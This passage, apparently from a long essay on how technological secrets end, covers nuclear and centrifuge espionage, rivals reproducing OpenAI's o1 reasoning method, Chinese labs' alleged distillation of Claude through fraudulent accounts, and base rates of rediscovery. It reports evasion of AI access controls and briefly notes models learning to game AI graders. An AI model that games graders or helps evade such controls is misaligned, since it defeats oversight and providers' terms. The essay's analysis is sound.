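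Iraq's failure had a similar mixture of causes. From the mid-1970s it spent heavily, searched the scientific literature thoroughly and bought much of what it needed from Western companies. By 1991 it still had no bomb, and its greatest weakness was a shortage of skilled people. But Israel had bombed its reactor in 1981, which forced Iraq onto the harder route of enriching uranium. The shortage of skilled people and the shortage of material would each have slowed the programme.

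There is also evidence against giving tacit knowledge too much weight. MacKenzie and Spinardi found that all the foreign programmes known by 1995 seem to have succeeded in their first tests. They also think tacit knowledge mattered less for the later step to the hydrogen bomb, since three of the four countries that followed the United States made that step faster than it had.

Their evidence convincingly supports the narrower claim that every country with stolen papers still needed many trained scientists and engineers. It is uncertain whether a lack of such people determined how long the work took, because the same countries were usually also waiting for plutonium or uranium.

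### Zippe takes the centrifuge west

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast to separate the lighter atoms, which reactors and bombs need, from the heavier ones. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* recounts that the Manhattan Project considered the machine during the war. Groves and his advisers dropped it because the centrifuges kept breaking down, and chose gaseous diffusion, which was more certain but extremely expensive.

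The United States gave up an early lead when it decided that centrifuges could not compete with the diffusion plants it already had, while Europeans stayed interested (Kemp, 2009, *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development*). Five years later, American spies learned that the Soviet Union had made important advances.

Those advances came partly from captured Germans and Austrians. One was Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer and prisoner of war. Wood, Glaser and Kemp write in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* that American intelligence agents intercepted him when the Soviet Union released him in the summer of 1956. They write that he eventually agreed to go to the University of Virginia and repeat the work he had done in captivity.

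Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* adds that Zippe first joined Degussa, a German company. At a conference in 1957 he realised that his Soviet team had been ahead of everyone else, and he then patented the design. From 1958 to 1960 he worked in Virginia with Jesse Beams, the leading American specialist. That work led to new machines in the United States and in Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany.

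The same article mentions some analysts' estimate that German scientists sped up the Soviet nuclear weapons effort by as much as five to ten years. That is hard to believe for the first bomb. It would mean that, without them, the Soviet Union could not have tested one until 1954 at the earliest. The first bomb also used plutonium, so centrifuges contributed nothing to it. A large German contribution to the centrifuge itself is quite plausible.

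The Soviet secret ended as Meissen's did, when someone who had done the work left and did it again for a new employer. Zippe had not chosen to work for the Soviets, so calling him a thief would be unfair, but the Soviet Union lost exclusive knowledge that it had not agreed to share. He also brought his new employer the practical skill that the British and Soviet bomb teams had found missing from their papers.

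The design did not stay secret in the West either. The University of Virginia had agreed to exchange information freely with Degussa, and Zippe's final report of 1960 was unclassified. Copies spread abroad, and the director of Iraq's programme later said that he had obtained one. American officials were by then trying to tighten controls. According to the National Security Archive, they were concerned that the German and Dutch programmes were completely uncontrolled and that Brazil had already bought machines. Classifying American work would achieve little if German or Dutch technology stayed public.

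The four governments reached their secrecy understanding in 1960, too late to withdraw that report. The understanding could still protect their engineers' later improvements, and Abdul Qadeer Khan took those.

### Khan's theft

Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for an engineering firm called FDO. The firm served Urenco, the centrifuge company of Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. In 1974 he gained access to classified centrifuge designs, according to Nuclear Engineering International. He took what he had learned back to Pakistan, which built its enrichment programme on Urenco technology. The stolen technology then spread to Iran, according to the National Security Archive.

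Khan was an unusually valuable thief because he had both documents and experience. He had seen a working industry from the inside, as Stölzel had at Meissen, and he knew which companies supplied its parts. Pakistan also had scientists and engineers who could turn his information into a working plant. The country tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

Libya, by contrast, bought centrifuge designs and equipment from Khan's network but never got a working enrichment plant. R. Scott Kemp, an MIT nuclear engineer who has studied centrifuge programmes around the world, says in MIT News' *3 Questions* that even with a design, states still have to know how to run a research and development programme. He thinks Libya, and possibly Iraq, could not do so because of their own political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions.

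### Centrifuges without stolen designs

States could develop centrifuges without theft, although Pakistan and its customers relied on stolen designs. For *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) examined 21 centrifuge programmes in twenty countries, and his team interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran. More than a dozen of the twenty countries developed the technology independently, including some that never built nuclear weapons, such as Italy and Sweden.

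Kemp concludes that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign assistance or materials that exporters can control. He cites formerly secret studies by the American and British governments that support this view. He thinks the centrifuge was difficult to build at first, but that this barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary manufacturing tools improved beyond what a simple centrifuge required.

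Small teams could develop centrifuges. Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes Kemp's estimate that by the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant able to supply one bomb a year. Australia's programme began in the 1960s with two people and had three to six researchers in its first three years. By comparison, the wartime diffusion plant needed an industrial workforce and nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit.

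These numbers need some care because an estimate of who could build a plant doesn't show who did, and a few researchers who get a test machine working still have to build thousands of reliable ones. Kemp's sources also had reasons to slant their accounts. A programme director who had received secret help would gain prestige by denying it and might also protect a supplier, just as Soviet scientists had reason to play down what spies gave them.

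Some of these countries may not count as reinventors, because a country can develop a centrifuge without foreign assistance and still use information from elsewhere. A country that started from Zippe's 1960 report received no help and stole nothing, but it did not have to discover the design. For that country the secret had already ended, because Zippe had left the Soviet Union and an American university had then let him publish. A country would be a clear case of independent reinvention only if it worked out the same kind of machine before the report appeared or without knowing about it.

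Kemp's survey therefore shows that controlling designs and equipment could not keep capable states from building centrifuges, but not that most of them would have found Zippe's design by themselves. Experts in several countries had worked on centrifuges for years before Zippe's release without developing a machine as simple and practical as the Soviet one, which suggests that the design was hard to find, though fairly easy to follow.

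### Weapons that resist copying

The basic centrifuge became easier to build because its design could stay the same while manufacturing improved. Rivals that want to match the most advanced fighter aircraft do not have that advantage. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that military technology has become so much more complex that imitation is now harder than a century ago, despite globalisation and the internet.

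Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli compare two attempts to catch up with a rival's weapons. Before the First World War, Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, which had made older battleships obsolete. China has tried to match American stealth fighters and, in their view, has struggled. In an essay for War on the Rocks, they explain that a modern aircraft needs years of testing and refinement. Very small mistakes can make the whole system fail or expose it to enemy radar, and a rival cannot learn from stolen files about all the mistakes its own factories will make.

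Writing in The Washington Post, Gilli and Gilli argue against some alarming predictions about hacking. Richard Clarke, a defence analyst, warned that China could steal all of America's research and development, and Keith Alexander, a former head of the NSA, feared that cyber-espionage would bring about the greatest transfer of wealth in history. Gilli and Gilli think a thief gets much less than this, because having the data is only a small part of being able to build a weapon.

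The article drew responses from Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh, published with the two authors' reply in Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019), *Correspondence*. Even without that exchange, two cases are not many for a claim about how technology has changed over a century. Nobody knows how good Chinese fighters would have been without espionage. The stolen data might have saved China ten years and still left it behind, so a remaining gap does not show that the data was of little use.

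The value of a stolen design also depends on how good the resulting weapon has to be. Gilli and Gilli ask whether a rival can match the best American aircraft, but China may not need to. A slightly worse fighter in larger numbers, or a radar designed with knowledge of the American aircraft's weaknesses, could take away much of the American advantage. The standard for a first atomic bomb was even lower, because a heavy, inefficient bomb could still destroy a city.

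### When theft supplies a capability

Theft gives a rival a technology it would otherwise never have had only if the rival can use what it steals but could not have developed the technology itself. If it could have, theft only gives it the technology sooner. Few countries were in the first position with the atomic bomb, because using the design took factories, money and trained people, and a country that had all of these could usually design a bomb too. The Soviet Union showed that it could in 1951, when it tested a bomb of its own design. The stolen description had given it a bomb sooner, probably by two years or less.

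Stealing the plutonium would have been worth more than stealing the plans, because it would have removed the largest part of the job without the thief needing to know how to make plutonium. The value of a theft therefore depends heavily on how much work remains after it. Vienna only had to build kilns and find clay after the potter Stölzel brought his knowledge there, whereas the Soviet Union still had to create an industry after receiving Fuchs's information.

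Pakistan is the country most likely to have gained its capability through theft. In 1974 it had enough trained people to use Urenco's designs, but the tools for building centrifuges were still hard for a developing country to obtain, and Khan's knowledge of suppliers helped Pakistan get them. Without him, Pakistan might have waited many years for centrifuges or settled for plutonium. If Kemp is right that the technical barrier fell during the 1970s and 1980s, the same theft in 1990 would have saved Pakistan much less time.

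## Reasoning models: how rivals matched OpenAI's o1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI hid the reasoning from users and did not publish how it trained the model. By the end of January 2025, two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, had published papers on their own reasoning models.

The secret behind o1 lasted a few months, so it can't confirm or refute a claim about secrets that lasted for years, but it can show whether AI secrets end in the same ways. AI companies can also put millions of questions to a rival's product and train their own model on the answers, an option that potters and bomb designers lacked.

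### What OpenAI revealed and what it hid

Earlier language models could reason step by step when users asked them to. OpenAI's advance was to train a model to do this well through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored highly.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, reports results on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. The company's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the 2024 problems on average. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74 percent. It solved 83 percent when OpenAI took the most common of its 64 answers to each problem.

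OpenAI also disclosed a lot about how it built o1. It named reinforcement learning as the technique and described how the model learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change approach when it was stuck. Two graphs showed that accuracy kept rising as the company used more computing power for training and as it let the model work longer on each question. The announcement included the model's reasoning on several difficult problems.

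OpenAI did not explain how it scored the attempts, which problems it trained on, or how it adjusted the model afterwards. In normal use, people saw only a summary of the reasoning. The company said it wanted to monitor the raw reasoning for signs of manipulation, so it could not train the model to make that text presentable. It also cited user experience and "competitive advantage" as reasons for hiding the raw reasoning. Rivals could have trained their own models on it.

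OpenAI's announcement therefore showed rivals not only that a reasoning model was possible, but also which technique to try and that putting more resources into it would probably improve results. Soviet scientists had similarly learned from the Smyth Report that plutonium would work in a bomb. Rivals still had to work out how to apply OpenAI's technique.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek's training method in detail. DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a large model trained to predict text, and applied reinforcement learning without first showing it examples of good reasoning. It called the result R1-Zero.

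During training, the model receives a question with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics problem. It is instructed to write its reasoning before its answer, and it makes 16 separate attempts. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives one point for a match and none otherwise. For programming problems, the program runs the model's code on test cases. The model also gets credit for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places, but nobody grades the reasoning itself.

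The training software then compares each attempt with the rest of the group. It subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here r is an attempt's score and A is its advantage over the group. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and all of them follow the format. Counting only the points for correctness, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one attempt is correct, it gets about +3.9, so a rare success on a hard problem has more influence. If all 16 are right or all wrong, the model has nothing to learn from the comparison.

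Finally, the software adjusts the model's weights to make the word choices in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. To keep training stable, it limits how much one update can change the model and penalises the model for drifting too far from a recent copy of itself. Each step used a total of 512 attempts at 32 questions, so the 10,400 steps used about 5.3 million attempts.

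This procedure is called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. DeepSeek's researchers had introduced it in 2024 as an alternative to a well-known 2017 method that required more computing power. The older method needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well an attempt will score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead.

Before this training, the model solved 15.6 percent of the AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt. Afterwards it solved 77.9 percent, or 86.7 percent when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers. Its responses also grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. At one point in training, the model suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often when it reconsidered a step.

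The researchers had to settle questions that OpenAI's announcement left open, including whether to use another AI model to score the reasoning attempts. They decided against it because a model in training tends to find ways to get high scores from an AI grader without solving the problem.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, the researchers went back to the base model and trained it on several thousand cleaned-up examples, most of which began as R1-Zero's own output. They then used more reinforcement learning, trained the model on about 800,000 examples, roughly three quarters of which involved reasoning, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. The table compares both models' scores with those OpenAI published for o1 in September 2024.

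| Test | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 77.9% | 79.8% | 74.4% |
| GPQA Diamond, difficult science questions | 75.8% | 71.5% | 77.3% |
| Codeforces rating, competitive programming | 1444 | 2029 | 1673 |

R1 clearly performed at a similar level to o1. The small gaps between them mean little, because each company tested its own models and the conditions may have differed. OpenAI also had four more months to improve o1 before R1 appeared.

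Moonshot AI published *Kimi k1.5: Scaling reinforcement learning with LLMs* in the same month as DeepSeek's paper. The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba followed in March 2025 with QwQ-32B, which it introduced with the phrase "Embracing the power of reinforcement learning". *Beyond Model Scaling* (2026), a paper on reasoning models, cites both. Within about six months of OpenAI's announcement, three Chinese companies were promoting reinforcement learning, the technique OpenAI had named. This suggests that a capable laboratory could develop a working method fairly easily once it knew which technique to pursue.

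### Whether R1 was independent

Mint reported that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation (training one model on another's outputs) soon after R1 came out in early 2025. A year later, *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* in Tom's Hardware noted that OpenAI had still not explained the accusation in detail.

DeepSeek responded in an appendix to its revised paper. Guo and colleagues write that the base model's training text came only from ordinary web pages and e-books. They acknowledge that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so the base model might have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly. They deny deliberately including OpenAI's output in the final phase of that training.

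This admission matters because reinforcement learning can only reward good attempts the model already sometimes makes. Guo and colleagues say the base model's exposure to a lot of written reasoning helped it produce plausible solutions. If OpenAI's models wrote some of that text, OpenAI unintentionally helped with R1.

The help was probably small, though. The base model solved 15.6 percent of the AIME problems, only slightly more than GPT-4o. Most of the improvement came later, from the model's own attempts and a program that checked the answers. The final R1 scored only about two percentage points higher on AIME than R1-Zero, so even if DeepSeek used OpenAI's answers in the later stages, they could not explain much of R1's ability in mathematics.

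This account relies on DeepSeek's description of its own work. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning, but rivals could still distill the model by training on its answers. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from o1 and translating them to make 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's models. A Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, describes this project. DeepSeek could have done something similar, but its published method did not require o1's answers, and nobody has publicly shown that it used them.

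R1 is therefore best classified as a reinvention by a rival that had received a strong hint. Evidence that DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero on o1's answers would change that classification. It is harder to determine how long OpenAI alone had the method. OpenAI announced o1 four months before DeepSeek published R1, but each company had the method for some time before making its work public.

ChatGPT may have influenced DeepSeek more than o1 did. AI Under Heaven, a newsletter about Chinese AI, quotes a source familiar with the company who thinks DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT in 2022. At the time, DeepSeek was also considering nuclear fusion and air taxis. ChatGPT's success persuaded DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, to bet on language models.

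### The accusations of 2026

In 2026 the argument shifted from R1 to whether Chinese companies were copying American models on a large scale. In a memo to a US House committee on 12 February, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories, according to TechInformed. Just Security reports that OpenAI also accused DeepSeek's employees of writing code to collect its models' answers automatically and of using intermediaries to get around its access restrictions.

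Eleven days later Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It based the attributions on internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other companies.

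Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers for reinforcement learning. Written-out reasoning is the kind of text that American companies try to hide. Although DeepSeek started the dispute, it accounted for only about 1 percent of the exchanges. Its 150,000 exchanges were also fewer than the 800,000 examples it used in one stage of training R1. These figures give little support to the idea that DeepSeek owed its position to copying Claude, although Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected.

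The numbers then grew quickly. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting more than 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described activity the company had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One of the distillation cases involved Anthropic's most powerful class of models.

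Press accounts of the September figures differ slightly. The Hindustan Times reports that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) puts the total at nearly 200 million exchanges and attributes 151 million of them to Alibaba. On either count, Alibaba accounted for at least three quarters of the total. The increase since February does not reliably measure growth, because the figures cover different companies and periods and Anthropic may have become better at detecting such campaigns.

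*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the American policy group SCSP, warns that nobody has independently verified the figures in Anthropic's February and June disclosures. Anthropic has reasons to emphasise the problem, since it sells access to Claude and supports American restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China. In its February post, Anthropic argued that China's rapid progress did not prove the restrictions had failed, because that progress depended significantly on American models.

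In August researchers reported that outsiders had been able to recover some of the reasoning that American companies hide, but one of the researchers told The Stack there was "no proof" that any Chinese laboratory had trained on it.

In November, Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents and found that distillation in China went well beyond the companies Anthropic had named. In one paper, Alibaba's researchers described using OpenAI's models to write training material in languages other than Chinese. In another, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating several AI agents. The researchers published their methods, which suggests they saw this as ordinary research.

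Chinese officials took the same view. When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. It said it was open to acting against cases that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no specific commitments. On 1 August *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory magazine, dismissed the American accusations and called distillation a legitimate way to keep AI development open. Some Chinese researchers also call the accusations hypocritical, because American companies trained their models on other people's work.

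### A copy without the plans

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, overstates what distillation achieves when he says that China is "in effect, stealing the weights" of the best American models. A company that distils a model must still build and train its own, and gets only the abilities that its questions draw out, whereas stolen weights would give it the whole model at once. Reuters reports that distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do.

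Distillation also differs from reinvention, because the rival depends on the holder's product. The rival's new model can learn to solve problems in a way that the rival's engineers never worked out themselves. Distillation therefore gives a company a working product without the training method, the reverse of Fuchs's theft, which gave the Soviet Union a description of the bomb but not a bomb.

Among the older endings, reverse engineering is the closest match to distillation. But someone who takes a lock apart learns how it works, while a company that distils a model may learn very little about how its maker trained it, so it has to start again when the next model comes out. Anthropic saw this happen while MiniMax was preparing its own model. Within 24 hours of a new Claude release, MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to the newer version.

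Distillation is legal in itself, and Anthropic itself calls it a widely used and legitimate method, since companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. OpenAI's terms restrict using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions. Anthropic forbids this without permission and does not sell access to Claude in China. Breaking such terms is a breach of contract but not necessarily theft.

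American trade secret law supports arguments on both sides. A company that sells a model's answers to the public has arguably exposed the model to reverse engineering, as the Chicago Lock Company did with its locks. But the companies Anthropic accused allegedly used thousands of accounts under false pretences, which could count as improper means. SCSP likewise considers authorisation the key distinction.

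Anthropic has asked Congress to declare industrial-scale distillation illegal, which suggests it does not think existing law is clear enough. The US government has threatened to act without a new law. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that firms whose covert distillation amounted to theft could face sanctions. Some Chinese developers have since asked their own regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection.

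A count of secrets should put distillation in its own category and record what the rival gained. R1-Zero's training recipe was a reinvention. If a later Chinese model writes software well because it trained on Claude's answers, its maker has copied an ability, but Anthropic's method of training Claude may still be secret.

### How much distillation contributes

Distillation works when a company has permission and plenty of data. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, which raised the small model's score on a popular mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 percent, according to the Hindustan Times. Answers from American models are especially useful to a Chinese company with few advanced chips, because reinforcement learning uses a lot of computing power on failed attempts. The company can instead collect successful solutions from those models and keep its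 own chips for training.

It is much harder to say how far behind Chinese companies would be without distillation. Researchers put Chinese AI about three to six months behind the best American models. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, which would mean it saves Chinese companies roughly three to six months. The newspaper does not explain how he reached his estimate, and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

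An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Test scores cannot separate China's own progress from what it gained through distillation, as SCSP points out. SCSP tracks the gap between American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests. The American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when R1 appeared, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, the American model Claude Fable 5 was 5 points ahead of Moonshot's Kimi K3. The gap was smallest before the distillation campaigns for which dates are public, but earlier campaigns may have gone unnoticed.

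People also often cite as evidence that Chinese models sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. A model could learn this through distillation, but also from web pages full of chatbot answers, like those in DeepSeek's training data.

There is good evidence of original Chinese work. DeepSeek developed GRPO and multi-head latent attention, a technique that makes models more efficient to run. AI Under Heaven describes Chinese laboratories as world leaders in efficiency research. Judging by papers at a leading conference, more than half of the top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, though some of them work in other countries.

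Much of this original work goes into products that resemble American ones. AI Under Heaven observes that Chinese equivalents usually arrive four to six months after a new American model or feature. In July 2024, before o1 came out, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang, warned that China would always be a follower if it did not close the gap between originality and imitation.

Zhang Yiming, the founder of the Chinese internet company ByteDance, reportedly acted on the same concern in July 2026, when he told staff that the company would not distil other companies' models. This extended a 2023 ban on distilling models whose weights are private, which ByteDance had adopted after distilling from OpenAI's products. According to the Chinese outlet LatePost, Zhang argued that distillation could keep closing the gap with the leaders but would make it difficult to overtake them. The Information, an American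 outlet, however, reported that the motive was to avoid angering the White House.

Zhang admitted that giving up distillation was causing ByteDance to fall behind. His admission is useful evidence that distillation helps, since he had little reason to exaggerate his company's problems. ByteDance can tolerate the delay because it earns money from other products, but smaller companies under pressure to release new models may not be able to.

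Anthropic's latest countermeasures against distillation may provide a better test. The company says they reduced the data that distillers collected by 90 to 99 percent, at a possible cost of 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. If Khan is roughly right and other American companies block distillation as effectively, Chinese models should fall several months further behind. Anthropic has cautioned that the measures may not keep working, so the test could end before the result is clear.

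## How often ideas are found twice: papers, patents and software flaws

Porcelain, public-key cryptography and the hydrogen bomb show that rivals can reinvent a secret. But writers remember these cases because they are dramatic, so researchers can't use them to estimate how likely reinvention is for a secret picked at random. For that, they have to count the ideas found only once as well as those found again.

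In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 discoveries that two or more people had made independently. (Roughly) Daily (2025) reports that Robert Merton found 261 in 1961. Merton also noticed that writers had independently discovered the idea of multiple discovery many times since at least the early 19th century.

These lists show that several people can have the same idea, but they can't show how often this happens because they omit discoveries that only one person made. Merton's 261 examples would make double discovery common if they came from 1,000 discoveries, but very rare if they came from a million.

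### Counting scientific papers

Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several studies that tried to start from a whole population of ideas. In the oldest, Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists in 1966. About 63 percent said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their career, and 1.2 percent said it had already happened on their current project. The second figure is more useful for estimating a rate. Clancy assumes respondents were halfway through their projects on average, so he doubles it to about 2.5 percent per project.

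The most complete count covers structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They usually submit each finished model to a database that keeps it confidential until publication. Hill and Stein used these submissions to find cases between 1999 and 2017 where separate teams were working on the same protein or closely related ones. This happened for 2.9 percent of proteins.

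Other methods give more scattered results. Painter and colleagues found that 5.6 percent of 3,488 technical terms new to evolutionary medicine appeared in more than one paper in their first year. That probably overstates the rate of independent discovery, because one author could have written both papers. Bikard searched a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers for pairs that other scientists habitually cite together, and found 10,927. His method misses many cases because it works only for papers with enough citations, but Clancy thinks it still suggests a rate well below 3 percent.

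### What a yearly rate means over decades

Clancy then asks what would happen if a discoverer dropped an idea without publishing it. A secret presents the same problem, since everyone else has to find the idea again. If the chance that somebody finds it is p each year, the chance that it is still unfound after n years is:

$$(1-p)^n$$

If an idea has a 2 percent chance of being found each year, it has a 67 percent chance of staying unfound for 20 years. If the yearly chance is 3 percent, that falls to 54 percent. These figures assume that a project takes one year. If it takes two, the 2 to 3 percent risk applies to every two years instead, and the chance of staying unfound rises to between 74 and 82 percent.

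The calculation assumes that the yearly chance is constant. It could rise as new tools and related discoveries make the idea easier to find, as happened with the gas centrifuge when ordinary manufacturing improved. It could also fall if people in the field turn to other problems.

It also assumes that all ideas are equally likely to be found again. Suppose instead that nine ideas in ten have a 1 percent chance of being found again each year and the tenth has a 15 percent chance. The average is 2.4 percent, close to what the studies found. After 20 years, 82 percent of the less likely ideas would still not have been found again, compared with only 4 percent of the more likely ones. An average is therefore little help in judging a particular secret unless one knows how many people are looking for it.

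Clancy's figures may also underestimate how often secrets are rediscovered. Scientists usually abandon a problem once they learn that someone has solved it, but they don't learn this when the solution is secret. Diffie and Hellman kept working on public-key cryptography partly because they did not know that GCHQ already had it.

### Counting patents

Until 2013, American patents went to the first person to invent something rather than the first to apply. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office held a proceeding called an interference to decide who had invented it first. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares them with about 6.3 million successful applications from the years that probably produced those cases, which gives a rate of 0.02 percent. This is roughly a hundredth of the rate for scientific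 papers, even if every interference involved a true double invention.

An interference could identify only inventors who applied at about the same time. To estimate how often people reinvent things later, Clancy looks at 1.4 million patents issued between 1999 and 2007. Over the following decade, examiners cited about 14 percent of them when rejecting a newer application as not original enough. Many applicants get past such a rejection by narrowing their claims, so the overlap may be slight.

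In a second set of data, examiners rejected 56 percent of applications at some point for lack of novelty, and 32 percent of applications never became patents. Even if lack of novelty explained all of those failures, only 57 percent of the novelty rejections would have ended an application. Multiplying 14 percent by 57 percent gives 8 percent of patents reinvented in a decade, or about 0.8 percent a year.

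The 8 percent that Clancy calls an upper bound covers only reinventions that reached the patent office. It misses inventors who found an earlier patent and gave up. It also includes people who read an existing patent and tried to patent a slightly different version. This second group may be large. In 2000 the patent office began publishing many applications 18 months after filing, rather than only once the patent was granted. Lück and colleagues found that this reduced overlapping applications by only 5 to 15 percent, so most of the overlap evidently did not occur because inventors couldn't see what others had filed.

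### Important ideas attract more searchers

In the protein data, a second discovery was more likely when a protein looked promising from the start. Hill and Stein predicted how often other scientists would cite each protein's structure, using only facts available before anyone began work, such as whether the protein occurs in humans. Proteins with higher predicted citations attracted far more teams. The most popular group of related proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Proteins with more than one discoverer averaged 26 citations over the next five years, compared with 17 for the others.

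Hagstrom's survey is consistent with this, since more-cited scientists were more likely to say that somebody had beaten them to a result. When rejecting later applications, examiners also cited valuable patents more often, although the problems with that measure remain.

To illustrate the effect, Clancy assumes that an important idea has a 10 percent chance of being rediscovered each year. At that rate, it would have a 12 percent chance of going 20 years without being rediscovered. Because the 10 percent was not measured, the 12 percent is not a forecast, but it shows how much the result depends on the yearly rate.

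The ideas most at risk of being lost are important ones that do not look important beforehand. Few people search for them, so if one person gives up, nobody else may try for decades. Technology secrets are rarely neglected in this way once rivals know they exist. OpenAI named its technique when it announced o1, which probably led many people to quickly take up a method that few had been pursuing.

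### What Soviet and American mathematicians missed

Wars and political divisions show what happens when two communities cannot read each other's work. During the First World War, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of scientists' citations that went to enemy research fell by 85 percent. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger compared the titles of papers from the two sides and found that their subjects drifted further apart each year, so scientists had not simply gone on making the same discoveries in parallel.

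The Cold War separated mathematicians for much longer. Borjas and Doran describe how Andrei Kolmogorov built a school of probability research in Moscow from the 1930s and attracted students such as Vladimir Arnold, who opened up a new branch of geometry. American mathematicians did much less work in these fields than their numbers would suggest. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might help. After the Iron Curtain fell, he asked a Soviet mathematician and learned that researchers in the Soviet Union had done a lot of work on such problems.

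American mathematicians also began citing Soviet papers much more often once contact resumed, so Diaconis was not the only one to find something new in them. But the number of mathematics papers and the citations they received changed little, which would be surprising if the Americans had been missing many central results. Either the most important ideas had already reached the Americans, or both sides had found them independently.

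Mathematicians on the two sides also chose different problems, so their isolation is weaker evidence about rivals who badly want the same thing. It mainly shows that an idea can go undiscovered for decades when nobody is looking for it. By contrast, the Soviet Union and the United States both wanted a hydrogen bomb, and their scientists reached the same design idea within three years of each other.

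### Software flaws as a population of secrets

Scientists and inventors usually want to publish, whereas some people who find flaws in software want to keep them secret. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something it shouldn't, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of it. If the software's maker has not released a fix, the flaw is a "zero-day". Intelligence agencies and criminals collect zero-days because they can be used even against carefully maintained computers.

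Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied a private collection of more than 200 such exploits for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. The collection covered 2002 to 2016. In the median year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76 percent of the flaws, though the results varied a great deal. The figure was 0.87 percent over 90 days and 40 percent over the whole 14 years.

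The flaws' average life expectancy was 6.9 years. About a quarter lasted no more than 1.5 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. If every flaw had faced the same constant risk, with a quarter gone in the first 1.5 years, only a quarter would have survived past about 7.3 years. The longest-lived quarter survived well beyond that, which suggests that others found the easy flaws early and left the hard ones, as in the example of obscure and popular ideas.

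These lifetimes do not fit the yearly rate well, since a constant 5.76 percent risk would give an average life of about 17 years. Part of the difference may come from flaws that their own finders disclosed, or from a few years with many rediscoveries, which would barely affect a median. The yearly rate is therefore less certain than a figure of 5.76 percent suggests.

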